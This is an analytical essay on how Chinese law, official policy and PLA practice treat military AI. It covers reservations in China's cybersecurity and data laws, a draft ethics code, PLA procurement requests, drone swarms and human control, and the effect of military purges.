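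Several commentators in China argued over the same dispute that companies may choose whether to work for the military but can't dictate how it uses their technology, according to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*. The Atlantic Council notes the irony, since Washington has long said that Chinese law compels companies to help the state. A Chinese engineer could read these articles as a description of their own position, though publishing a similar article about a Chinese company that refused the PLA would presumably be much riskier.

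The argument can also become a reason to develop military AI faster. CSET found that Chinese experts frequently cited the gap with the United States to justify faster research and more investment. Ding and Jiang discuss the dangers of military AI at length, but their first recommendation is that China get better at fighting with it. In either country, an officer who wants another year to test a drone can be told that the other side won't wait. CSET also says it is unclear whether China would hold back if the United States did.

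### Chinese authors who include China

Some Chinese scholars count China among the causes of the danger, which contradicts the claim that it is only responding. Qi (2026), who teaches at Peking University, argues in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that the problem is worse than an ordinary security dilemma, in which two countries that want only to be safe end up frightening each other. Qi thinks both countries hope AI will change the status quo in their favour, and that they could therefore "win the race but lose security".

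Other writers call on both countries to reduce the risks without saying that both caused them. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a collection from Tsinghua's CISS, Xiao Qian writes that both countries are responsible for reducing the risks of AI, but asks only Washington to change its mindset. In the same collection, Sun Chenghao suggests that the two countries see themselves as "co-risk bearers", a term that leaves open who created the risk.

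These texts are in English and may have been worded for foreign readers, but the idea also appears in Chinese. In an article from about 2019, Feng Yujun and Chen Yu named China alongside the United States and Russia as powers racing to develop new military technology, and linked the race to the collapse of arms control. They wanted China to take on more responsibility for international security.

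Ding and Jiang end by asking great powers "such as China and the United States" to restrain themselves, and at least one of their proposals could require a concession from China. They suggest that China consider pressing all nuclear-armed states to give up launching on warning, a capability the US Defense Department believes China is developing.

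## How civilian AI rules treat defence uses

China regulates civilian AI in some detail, but these rules mostly don't apply when the PLA adapts civilian products, such as the DeepSeek model in its robot dogs. If they did, they would limit what the PLA could do with those products. Some official documents cover military AI, but the ones that cover it most fully can't be enforced. Others leave it to the CMC, and several don't mention it.

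| Document | Military use | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| AI development plan, 2017 | Included, as something to promote | Government policy |
| Governance principles, 2019 | Not mentioned | Ethical principles |
| Ethical norms, 2021 | Not mentioned, though the scope is broad | Ethical principles |
| Position paper on military applications, 2021 | The whole subject | Diplomatic text |
| Position paper on AI ethics, 2022 | No separate rules | Diplomatic text |
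| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Included briefly | Diplomatic text |
| Science ethics review measures, 2023 | A CMC body is among the issuers | Binding administrative rules |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | Touches on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile uses | Technical guidance |
| Arms control white paper, 2025 | Included | Policy and diplomatic text |
| AI ethics review measures, 2026 | Not mentioned | Binding administrative rules |
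| Data Security Law, 2021 | Military data left to the CMC | Statute |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended in 2025 | Military networks left to the CMC | Statute |
| Scholars' draft AI law | Left to the CMC | Unofficial proposal |

### Policy and ethics, 2017 to 2021

The State Council, China's cabinet, promoted military AI in its 2017 development plan. It wanted AI to support 指挥决策、军事推演、国防装备 (command decisions, military simulation and defence equipment), and civilian and military researchers to share their results. It also promised laws and ethical norms for AI, but attached none to the military projects.

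A committee of experts under the science ministry wrote the 2019 principles and the 2021 norms. Under the principles, developers should avoid misuse, and abuse and malicious use are forbidden (避免误用，禁止滥用、恶用). The principles don't mention weapons, so it is unclear whether a lawful missile strike would count as abuse.

The norms are harder to classify. Article 2 of the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) covers "natural persons, legal persons and other related institutions" that manage, develop, supply or use AI, and it counts buying and operating AI products as use. Armies do both, so the wording does not exclude them. The committee probably wasn't thinking of armies, though, since the science ministry's announcement mentions public concern about privacy, prejudice, discrimination and fairness. The announcement calls the norms "ethical guidance" (伦理指引), and a PLA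 unit that ignored them would not be breaking the law.

Some of these civilian ideas have reached military experts anyway. The CISS glossary of military AI terms, whose drafters included PLA academics, lists the 2019 principles among its sources for "trustworthy AI". It says people should be able to understand and audit how an AI system decides, but adds that this transparency must not harm the national interest. An army could use that exception to refuse to answer almost any question about a weapon.

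### What China tells other governments

China's most detailed official text on military AI is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted it to a UN weapons conference on 13 December 2021, according to a CISS report by Zhu Rongsheng.

Nearly every demand in the paper begins with "countries need to". Countries need to keep relevant weapon systems under human control, train the operators, set up a way of holding people accountable, regulate military AI in tiers, and avoid the "premature use" of technologies that may have serious consequences. The ministry gives no Chinese institution the job of turning these demands into regulations, though a staff officer could do so for many of them, for example by forbidding a brigade to use a targeting program until its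 operators had passed a course. The ministry is also cautious about requiring that humans be able to stop a system, asking only that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". Metcalf quotes a description of such documents as "more aspirational than actionable", which seems fair.

The ministry wants countries to restrict "the military use of AI data" but does not explain which data or how. Taken literally, this might stop an army from training its models on civilian photographs, yet the 2017 plan encourages that kind of exchange.

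The 2022 position paper was submitted to a meeting under the same weapons convention, but it covers AI in general and contains no separate rules for armies. The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls on all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI. The arms control white paper of November 2025 also treats military AI as a subject for international governance.

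The ministry came closer to domestic law in a 2025 UN submission, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security by the Application*, in which it asks all countries to "establish and improve domestic legal and regulatory systems", refine their ethical guidelines and test AI according to its level of risk. Each country may do so according to its "national conditions". China has published no such system for the PLA, so it hasn't shown that it has done what it asks of others. At a summit on military AI, a Chinese delegate promised that China would "maintain policy transparency", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Publishing any rules it has for the PLA would be an obvious way to keep that promise.

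### Ethics reviews and safety guidance

Ethics review is the only civilian procedure with a visible military connection. CSET's translation of the 2023 *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* lists nine civilian issuing bodies, including the science and health ministries, and one military body, the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, which helps direct military research.

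The measures require a review of research that may create ethical risks to life and health or to public order, among other things. A drone that chooses its own targets would fit that description. However, the notice is addressed to provincial governments, State Council departments and "all relevant units" (各有关单位), and names no military organisation. The Commission's signature suggests that the managers of military research accepted the system, and they may have passed a version of it on to PLA laboratories. The signature doesn't show who would review a weapons project, or whether anyone has ever stopped one.

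The rules specifically for AI came later. Ten government departments adopted them on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other government departments jointly* (2026), and published them in April. A machine translation of the full text in b2fxxx's blog post *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026) does not mention the military. An ethics committee has to consider whether users can control and intervene in the system, whether it copes with extreme situations, and whether its logs allow investigators to trace responsibility, all of which any weapon reviewer would also want to know.

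A second panel of experts must review certain projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health. Again, the description fits many weapons. But the "competent authorities" who supervise the process are departments under the State Council, and the CMC is not under the State Council. The government seems to have had other risks in mind. When it launched a trial of the reviews in May, it named algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

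The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is technical guidance, best known for its scenario of a self-aware machine escaping human control. The passage closest to military matters, quoted in Li Qiang's CISS glossary entry, recommends "clear requirements" for using AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile contexts, to prevent misuse. The drafters were probably not thinking of China's own missile force, because the users they warn about are extremists and terrorists.

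### "Separately regulate"

Chinese statutes often deal with the military in a single sentence near the end, which leaves military matters to the Central Military Commission (CMC). Lawyers call this kind of clause a reservation. The Cybersecurity Law, for example, covers networks inside China and defines a network as computers or other terminals that gather, store, transmit and process information. Command posts and drone swarms fit that definition, so without a reservation the civilian cyberspace regulator could in theory inspect them.

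Article 79 of the *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (CSET, 2026) provides that the "Central Military Commission shall separately regulate the security protection of military networks." The army is still subject to law. Under China's Legislation Law, the Central Military Commission (CMC) makes military regulations on the basis of the constitution and statutes, and those regulations apply inside the armed forces. Article 79 leaves the rules for military networks to the CMC, but it sets no deadline for writing them and doesn't require the CMC to publish them.

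The Data Security Law of 2021 has a similar clause, but two English translations of it differ. In DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, a translation from a Stanford University project, the CMC formulates measures for military data "according to provisions separate from this Law". In the National People's Congress's English text, it formulates them separately "in accordance with this Law". The first version lets the CMC set its own rules, while the second binds it to the law's principles. The Chinese wording, 依据本法另行制定, supports the second. So the CMC should at least follow the law's general scheme, which includes grading data by importance and assessing risks. The Cybersecurity Law's reservation has no such phrase. The difference may not matter much in practice, since outsiders can't compare the CMC's measures with either law.

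Both clauses also concern only the security of networks and data, not the behaviour of weapons. A drone could destroy an ambulance without any failure of network or data protection. In 2025 legislators added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, under which the state "improves AI ethical norms" and strengthens risk monitoring. The article puts no duty on anyone who builds an AI system, civilian or military.

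A group of Chinese legal scholars has proposed a much broader reservation in a draft AI law that CSET translated. Article 95 would leave the CMC to regulate activities for the "military development and utilization of AI". The AGORA database of AI rules lists the draft, under the title *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, as proposed but not enacted.

The scholars' draft defines the reserved area by purpose, while the two existing laws define it by whose network or what data is involved. If a private company trained a targeting model for the army on its own computers, the Cybersecurity Law would still apply to those computers, but the scholars' draft could exempt the whole project from the AI law because of its military purpose.

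Under the draft, government departments, courts and doctors could use an AI system's decision only as a reference, and a person would make the actual decision. The Central Military Commission would decide what rule, if any, applied to an artillery commander.

### The CMC's own rules

Outsiders mostly know CMC regulations from short summaries such as Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military theory work* (2026), which lists the subjects covered but not the articles. The CMC has published no regulation specifically on AI, but its regulations on testing military equipment, which took effect in February 2022, presumably apply to weapons that use AI.

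The authorities are more open about military rules when civilians have to obey them. In 2025 the State Council and the CMC jointly published regulations to protect important military-industrial facilities, including weapons research and testing sites, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order on protection of military-industrial facilities* (2025). Jiang's *China unveils rules on dissemination of military information* (2025) reports that ten bodies, including the cyberspace regulator and the CMC's Political Work Department, issued a 30-article set of rules on spreading military information online. Civilians need to see rules to follow them, whereas the PLA can send its own members a classified order. Both sets of joint rules mainly protect the military from outsiders. Rules to prevent military AI from harming outsiders would bind only soldiers, so the CMC would have less practical need to publish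 them.

### Who could enforce them

Chinese regulators can fine companies up to 10 million yuan for the gravest failures under the Cybersecurity Law, such as a breakdown in the main functions of critical infrastructure. They have no comparable power over PLA units running military networks. Those units answer to their superiors and ultimately to the CMC. The constitution makes the CMC's chairman responsible to the National People's Congress, but the chairman, Xi, also leads the Party that controls the congress.

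Even for companies, ethical duties are weaker than security duties. Article 28 of the Data Security Law requires that new data technologies improve people's well-being and conform to social morality and ethics. The law's article on fines covers breaches of Articles 27, 29 and 30, but not Article 28. A company could therefore face a fine under that article for leaking its training data, but not for using the data unethically, unless it also broke another rule.

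The 2021 ethical norms and Framework 2.0 are voluntary, so nobody can punish a PLA unit for departing from them. The PLA could make either binding on its suppliers by writing it into their contracts. Other governments can cite the position papers when challenging China, and journalists can ask about them, but no court would enforce them.

### A draft code from a Beijing institute

Some Chinese ethicists have tried to fill the gap. In 2022 a group published the Defense AI and Arms Control Network's *Principles on Military Artificial Intelligence [Draft for Comments]*, which is on the website of the AI Ethics and Governance Institute, a research centre under Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. The draft names no individual authors and ends with an email address for comments and requests to join the network's experts.

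Its 15 principles apply to the whole life of a military AI system, from design to use. They include:

- using military AI for national defence and opposing its use for aggression;
- forbidding the use of lethal autonomous weapons;
- ensuring meaningful human control without overloading the people in charge;
- making an AI system's decisions explainable;
- carrying out strict technical and ethical assessments, with a way to trace responsibility;
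- preventing the spread of AI weapons.

The draft appears far stricter than the government's 2022 working paper, which would ban only weapons that have all five traits it lists. But the network doesn't define "lethal autonomous weapons", and if the term covers only the weapons the government classes as unacceptable, the draft's ban would be just as narrow.

The principle about overload is the most practical, and it has no close equivalent in the government's papers. It would help the naval officer who has to approve twenty shots in a minute. The principle on defence is less useful, because nearly every government describes its wars as defensive. The principle on avoiding the targeting of "specific groups of people" presumably refers to ethnic or religious groups, but it needs more careful wording because the law of war requires soldiers to target one specific group, enemy combatants.

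No Chinese ministry or PLA body is known to have adopted the draft. Zeng sat on the government's AI governance committee, so officials could easily have heard of it. The 2025 submission to the UN shares some of the draft's language, for example on human control and humanitarian law, but the foreign ministry had used that language in 2021, before the draft appeared.

### A chatbot in a defence laboratory

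Under China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI, a company must pass a security assessment and file its model with the cyberspace regulator before offering a chatbot to the public. The assessment concentrates on what the model writes, such as subversive or discriminatory text. A defence laboratory could then adapt the same model to read reconnaissance reports and draft a list of targets for an artillery brigade.

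The filing doesn't cover the new system because the 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, and providing a system to a brigade doesn't count as offering it to the public. The exemption removes little protection, since a model that never produces prohibited text could still list a clinic as a radar site.

Other duties depend on whether the laboratory belongs to the PLA or to a state-owned arms company, which is a civilian body even though it makes weapons.

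| Duty | Arms company's laboratory | PLA laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the network and keep logs for at least six months | Applies, with secrecy rules added, unless the network is military | For the CMC to regulate |
| Assess the risks to important data | Applies to civilian data, while the CMC regulates military data | The same, though nearly all its data is probably military |
| Put the AI project through an ethics review | Probably applies | No civilian authority supervises it |
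| Follow the content rules for public chatbots | Falls away | Falls away |

The ethics review could become stricter for the arms company. Under the 2026 measures, a public chatbot is exempt from review by the second panel of experts if the regulator already makes ethics a condition of filing. The target-listing system has no such filing, so it would not qualify for the exemption. If it counted as highly autonomous, the company would need the experts' review and then follow-up checks, generally at least every six months.

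The company could argue that the system isn't highly autonomous because an officer approves the list, however quickly. The measures also let an authority apply special rules to its own industry if they fit the spirit of the general ones. The agency that oversees the arms industry might therefore replace the review with its own secret procedure.

The chatbot's maker also keeps some duties. If it discovers a security flaw in its product, the Cybersecurity Law requires it to fix the flaw, tell its users and report it to the authorities. A laboratory that bought the model would get the warning, but one that downloaded a free copy might not, because the maker wouldn't know it was a user. Regulators would normally take a security flaw to mean something a hacker could exploit, which doesn't include a tendency to mistake clinics for radar sites.

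The scholars' draft would go further in civilian cases. A company that supplied a general model would share liability if it did nothing when it knew, or should have known, that someone was using an adapted version illegally. This would give suppliers a reason to check how customers use their models. But the draft exempts suppliers of open-source models and leaves military uses to the Central Military Commission. The chatbot's maker would therefore probably avoid liability because the use was military, and perhaps also because the model was open-source.

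The law of war applies to the brigade whichever laboratory did the work. Its officers must still verify their targets, and China must review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. That article also covers new "means or methods of warfare", but lawyers could disagree about whether a program that only drafts a list qualifies. If the PLA's reviewers treated the program as office software, no published Chinese rule would clearly require anyone to test whether it can tell a clinic from a radar site before the brigade uses it.

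## Whether these concerns change what the PLA does

A concern influences the PLA if the PLA does something it wouldn't have done without the concern. Fitting drones with an off switch, for example, wouldn't show that ethicists had influenced the PLA, because an army without ethicists would also want to be able to stop a runaway drone. The best evidence would be the PLA giving up some speed, range or export income for reasons that only ethics or law could explain.

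### Three hypotheses

The *constraint* hypothesis is that ethical and legal concerns hold the PLA back. The *coincidence* hypothesis is that the PLA does hold back, but only as much as it would without those concerns, because it wants reliable weapons that obey the Party. The *talk* hypothesis is that officers and officials voice the concerns, but the PLA makes its decisions without considering them. The concerns could still be sincere, since officers can believe what they write even if nobody in the procurement office reads it.

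Each hypothesis leads to different expectations:

| | Constraint | Coincidence | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations | Rules to protect civilians, and a body that can stop a project | Rules on testing, security and who commands | Principles for foreign readers, with no duties for PLA units |
| Procurement | Requirements about civilians, such as tests on ambulances | Requirements for accuracy, explainability and human confirmation | Requirements only for speed, range and numbers |
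| System design | Weapons that hold fire if the target may be a civilian | Weapons that crews can recall | Autonomous attack as a selling point |
| Exercises | Crews practise calling off strikes to spare civilians | Crews practise regaining control of lost drones | Crews practise only speed and mass |
| Exports | Refused sales, or sales without the autonomous modes | Limits that protect Chinese secrets | Any mode for any customer |

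To judge whether these concerns affect the PLA, outsiders usually look for human confirmation, explainability and off switches in its AI systems. Finding them would suggest that the concerns are more than talk, but it would not show that they constrain the PLA, because any competent army might want these features for its own purposes. The effect may also vary by weapon, since the PLA could be very careful with missiles but careless with cheap drones.

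### Rules and ethics bodies

Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, found no publicly accessible Chinese law or other measure that banned the development of autonomous weapons, and little information on whether the military was working on such a ban. They wondered whether China's restraints on civilian AI would carry over to the military. The clearest public sign of this since then, though an ambiguous one, is that a CMC body signed the 2023 rules for ethics reviews.

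PLA researchers have published more on making AI dependable. Wang and colleagues describe a framework from the PLA Army Research Institute for rating how vulnerable PLA AI systems are to attack, and several proposals for standard AI courses for officers. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, came closer to ethics in 2024, arguing that because AI models can't take responsibility, their users must ask suitable questions, understand the models' limits and set up clear ways of holding people accountable. Liu's aim, however, was to explain how to make operations succeed.

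This work fits the reliability half of the coincidence hypothesis. There is less support for the half about Party control. If the Party's need for obedience were slowing military AI, PLA researchers would probably be working on how to make AI politically reliable. Wang and colleagues found no PLA article or report specifically on that subject, although in the same period civilian departments issued rules on AI-generated content that included penalties for output that defames the PLA. They suggest that the PLA may simply assume its AI is politically reliable. (The journals they read are also unlikely places for an article on political loyalty.)

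### What the PLA asks suppliers for

Tenders are better evidence than speeches because a supplier who ignores a requirement may not get paid. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that list a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The PLA published 1,039 notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 percent, while their value rose by 12.5 percent.

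The PLA was therefore buying more AI while its newspaper was printing more warnings about AI. The figures make a general slowdown unlikely, but the warnings may still have had some effect, since purchases might have grown even faster without them.

Award notices contain little about what the PLA wanted. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, used the requests that come before the awards. They started with more than 9,000 from the same two years and read a large subset on command, intelligence and targeting. The PLA asked for, among other things:

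- a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles;
- software that automatically matches intelligence from several sources to a target's location;
- ways to recognise camouflaged people;
- technology to help missiles tell targets from background clutter;
- algorithms that judge damage to buildings from drone pictures.

Probasco and colleagues quote no requests that require a person to confirm an attack, a program to explain its choice of target, or a check on whether civilians are present. This is only weak evidence against the constraint hypothesis, because the three researchers weren't looking for such clauses. They also left out most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, and found none for major weapons systems. The PLA might also have a standing rule on human approval that individual requests don't need to repeat.

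Some requests are for systems that leave a person in charge. One was for displays of network traffic that would help human operators spot anomalies, and another was for a system that would suggest defences against hackers. Both would make the operator more effective, so the PLA would have reason to want them even without ethical concerns. The same is true of the request about missiles and clutter, because a missile that can tell a tank from a barn will destroy more tanks as well as kill fewer civilians.

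The PLA can set strict limits on error. It asked for an "erroneous capture rate" of less than one in 10 million for the cameras that guard its bases. Probasco and colleagues quote no comparable limit on how often a targeting program may mistake a civilian lorry for a missile launcher. Anyone with the full set of documents could check a random sample of targeting requests for one. If 300 requests contained no such limit, probably fewer than about 1 percent of all targeting requests include one.

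Many of the requests also set deadlines of three to six months, which leaves little time for a lawyer to influence the design. Most of the requests seem to be for prototypes, so a legal review could still come before the PLA adopts anything. But Article 36 already applies when a weapon is being studied and developed, so an army that took it seriously would involve lawyers early.

Private companies could bring civilian ethics into the PLA, since they fall under the civilian rules on ethics review. They make up nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two of the contracts McFaul and colleagues studied. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, they also lead in supplying the PLA with tools based on the Chinese model DeepSeek, and some military pilots of such systems are already under way. But competition works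 against this influence. McFaul and colleagues counted 3,789 bidders, and a company that insisted on an extra month of safety tests could lose the contract to one that didn't.

### Drones, swarms and robot dogs

Bode and colleagues name three Chinese loitering munitions, the CM-501, CH-901 and WS-43, that can reportedly fly autonomously and identify and locate targets. That description does not include the most important step, deciding to attack.

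A dispute about a Turkish drone shows how hard it is to establish whether a weapon needs human approval to attack. In 2021 a UN panel suggested that Kargu-2 munitions had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control. The manufacturer's chief executive replied that the drone couldn't select a target and attack unless an operator pushed the button. Both could be right if the drone has more than one mode. A PLA unit could likewise train with a drone that needs approval for every strike, then remove that requirement with a software update shortly before a war.

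The number of drones per operator is easier to observe. Wang and colleagues cite a January 2026 state television programme in which researchers from the National University of Defense Technology tested swarms of more than 200 drones under one operator. The drones divided up tasks such as watching several targets at once. This seems reasonable for reconnaissance, because an operator who misses something can look again. But if 20 of the 200 drones found something to attack within the same five minutes, the operator would have an average of 15 seconds to approve or refuse each strike. An army that arms swarms designed this way will find it hard to ensure that an operator meaningfully approves each attack, whatever its spokesmen have promised.

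Other designs keep people closer to the drones. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes the autonomous combat aircraft in the September 2025 parade as built to fly alongside piloted jets. A pilot a few kilometres away may be able to redirect a drone when jamming has cut its link to the ground. This helps maintain human control, but the PLA would also want it simply to avoid losing the drone.

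Displays are a poor guide to what the PLA can do. Companies have shown robots carrying machine guns at trade fairs in Beijing and Zhuhai, but the robot dogs in the requests that Probasco and colleagues read were for observation and surveillance. Before the parade, *People's Daily* wrote of a high level of "intelligence" among the forces taking part. According to Wang and colleagues, this covered the use of simulations to rehearse the parade as well as uncrewed weapons. In *‘AI is the key to global power status’* (2026), experts told Euronews that the extent of China's military AI remains unclear despite such shows.

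The weapons the PLA uses may also change its ethical standards. Bode and colleagues argue that armies gradually change what counts as proper human control by building and using weapons, without debating the standard in public. In air defence, they write, automation has left operators with a role that is both minimal and more complex, and people have come to accept it. If PLA officers spend ten years supervising swarms of 200, they may sincerely describe a single approval at launch as human control, and the same language in the Chinese debate would then permit much more.

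China's terms could probably be interpreted that broadly. Qiao-Franco and Bode (*Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, 2023) find "many shades of grey" in how China understands the relationship between people and machines, despite its repeated support for a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

### Exercises and exports

Exercises could be a good test of whether these concerns constrain the PLA, because they show what an army rewards. If umpires marked a crew down for hitting a civilian bus, that would be good evidence of constraint. Wang and colleagues found plenty of news about AI in training and simulation but don't describe any exercise like this, though they weren't looking for one. Even a published account might be misleading, because a unit could script the decision to spare civilians. Lim reports Rob Pierce's prediction that officers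 will script their exercises for fear of visible failure.

The lack of reports of autonomous attacks in PLA exercises isn't evidence of restraint either, because the PLA may not yet be able to carry them out well. Wang and colleagues note that even in the war between Russia and Ukraine, most drones are still flown by hand and don't coordinate with one another.

The best-known evidence on exports is a statement by the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, who said in November 2019 that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. As an official of a rival government, he had an interest in saying so, and the advertising may be exaggerated. Still, a company that advertises autonomous killing evidently expects it to attract customers and doesn't expect Beijing to object, so the concerns seem to be more talk than a constraint on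 exports.

In 2023 China's commerce ministry put export controls on certain drones and components, and banned companies from exporting other civilian drones for military use. So the government can limit a profitable trade. But these controls cover civilian products that end up in wars, and don't address how much autonomy a military drone should have.

The PLA Air Force combined ethics with marketing at a seminar in Zhuhai on 6 December 2026, the day before China's largest air show opened in the city. Xinhua's *Chinese Air Force calls for peaceful development of unmanned intelligence* (2026) reports that Chinese and foreign air force representatives attended, with more than 30 countries represented. A Chinese air force official told them that uncrewed intelligent technology raises governance problems that countries must solve together, and called for coordination on rules. The guests could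 also visit a product showcase and discuss intelligent perception, modular design and low-cost development.

It is somewhat significant that a branch of the PLA, rather than the foreign ministry, raised the subject with foreign officers. But Xinhua does not report that the air force offered to accept any specific limit, such as buying and recommending only drones that need human approval to fire. A general call for cooperation did not commit the air force to anything, and may have reassured some of China's potential customers.

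### Xi's call for wider use

At a Politburo study session on modernising the military in July 2026, Xi called for wider use of autonomous control and AI in defence, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by the Ukrainian news site Internetua (2026). A speech by Xi carries more authority than anything in *PLA Daily*, so this is the strongest single sign of acceleration in military AI.

The exact meaning of Xi's remark is less certain. "Autonomous control" could translate 自主控制, in which a machine steers itself, or loosely translate 自主可控, "independent and controllable", a stock phrase for technology that foreigners can't cut off. The account groups autonomous control with AI as new technologies, which favours the first meaning. If the second is correct, half of the remark would be about self-reliance, a current problem for the PLA. The same account mentions at least seven university laboratories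 that support the military and have been trying to get advanced Nvidia chips.

Xi also said in July that AI should always remain under human control. He could want both human control and more intelligent systems, but the instruction to add systems will probably have more effect. An officer can more easily show that his brigade has added intelligent systems than that it has increased human control, since the PLA has published no definition of human control to measure it by.

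Two August articles in *China Military Science* differ in a similar way. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads a PLA engineering university, wrote that algorithms should draw up the best plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time. A group from his university and the National University of Defense Technology proposed strengthening joint decision-making by people and machines, with algorithms helping commanders process information and develop their own plans.

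The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because "decisions" can include both which radio frequency to use and whether to sink a ship. Zhu wrote under his own name, so the article is not PLA policy. But he is a general who runs a university and can influence what its engineers study, and he published in a leading military journal.

Officers in combat units have gone further. In January 2025 Gao Kai and Chen Liang, of an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, proposed in *PLA Daily* that the army assign strikes the way an app assigns taxi rides. In the passage that Wang and colleagues translate, software takes a live list of targets, estimates which weapon would do the most damage to each, assigns the tasks and "autonomously" completes the attack. Gao and Chen call it a decision-support system (辅助决策系统). Here too the wording implies human command, but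 the proposal leaves no obvious decision for a person to make.

*PLA Daily* prints such articles alongside its long-standing reassurances that the commander has the last word, and those reassurances are some evidence of caution. But the evidence of caution consists almost entirely of statements, while the evidence of acceleration includes Xi's instruction and half a billion dollars of contracts. This pattern fits the view that the concerns are only talk. It also fits the view that they coincide with precautions the PLA already takes, if those precautions are hidden in its engineering. If the concerns were constraining the PLA, there should be at least a few visible sacrifices.

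### Purges and the experienced commander

Even if the PLA means what it says about commanders, it may be running short of suitable ones. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim describes them as the PLA's last two top leaders with substantial operational experience. He cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent holders and nearly half have interim ones.

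Lim argues that this undercuts the promise in *PLA Daily* that machines cannot replace experienced commanders. Xi is removing those commanders and investing in machines that might make up for their absence. *China's AI Arsenal* suggests that AI could compensate for weak officers. Lim adds that *PLA Daily* gives this idea almost no support, so Xi would be imposing it on an institution that publicly rejects it. If frightened officers falsify their reports, software trained on those reports will learn false information.

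Lim also thinks the vacancies are deliberate, or at least acceptable to Xi. The Party's Central Committee could fill the seats in a single meeting. Xi may think that loyalty is worth the damage, or that the commission no longer matters much because he runs the military through his own staff.

Lim reports that Joel Wuthnow considers the disruption temporary. Wuthnow expects commanders with better credentials to arrive in the late 2020s, but worries that they will have less standing to push back if Xi is too optimistic about a war. If he is right, the PLA will have competent officers to supervise its AI, but they may not dare to tell Xi that the AI's forecast of victory is wrong. Christopher Nye is more pessimistic. He expects the purges to destroy the informal networks that hold the officer corps together and leave Xi making decisions on information that doesn't reflect reality.

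Lim's argument has some weaknesses regardless of how long the vacancies last. The promise in *PLA Daily*, as he quotes it, is mainly that a human commander will decide and bear responsibility. An inexperienced general can do both, even if he does them badly. Zhang and Liu got their experience fighting Vietnam in the 1970s and 1980s, and it would be of limited help in judging a neural network. The person who approves a drone strike is also more likely to be a major than a member of the CMC.

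The PLA published the requests for decision-support software in 2023 and 2024, before Zhang and Liu were purged, so it can't have been trying to replace them specifically. But earlier purges had begun by then, and complaints about weak officers are much older. Armies with experienced officers also buy similar software, including the American Maven Smart System. Lim grants that the tension between the purges and the promise doesn't prove that substituting AI for commanders will fail.

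His strongest point is that a human check on AI is only useful if the human will sometimes reject the AI's advice. An acting commander who has watched his superiors disappear, and who knows that Xi wants more AI, has good reasons to approve whatever the system recommends. The PLA could then have a person review every AI recommendation and still get very little protection from it. This would fit the talk hypothesis even if every regulation required human approval and every unit obeyed.

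### What secrecy hides

Most of the evidence that could show whether these concerns change what the PLA does is secret. Restraint also leaves no public trace when it means not pursuing a project. If a legal adviser persuaded a general in 2024 to drop a plan for drones that hunt infantry, the PLA would have issued no tender for outsiders to find.

An army that limits its weapons has a good reason to hide the limits. If the PLA announced that its drones never fire within 50 metres of an ambulance, an enemy could protect its missile launchers by parking them near ambulances. But the PLA gains from showing off its swarms, because they may frighten Taiwan and attract buyers. Public evidence is therefore likely to make the PLA look less restrained than it is. It may also make the PLA look more capable than it is, and some of what looks reckless may involve weapons that don't work yet.

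The tender studies exclude classified documents, and McFaul and colleagues' data also lacks a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023. Probasco and colleagues give no references for the requests they quote, because the documents are sensitive and no longer online. Other researchers have to ask them for the originals to check a translation. The requests also don't show whether anyone delivered a working product or whether a unit adopted it.

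### How far policy binds other armies

The American military has published more than the PLA, but its policy binds it only loosely. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, requires human judgment only in flexible terms. As Bode and colleagues point out, it sets up a review process but doesn't prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, as it did in 2023.

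The Pentagon's directive names the officials who must approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding, which no public Chinese document does. A member of Congress can therefore ask whether those officials gave their approval, and skipping the review would break a known rule. If a PLA officer fielded a similar weapon without any review, outsiders could not point to a rule that the officer had broken.

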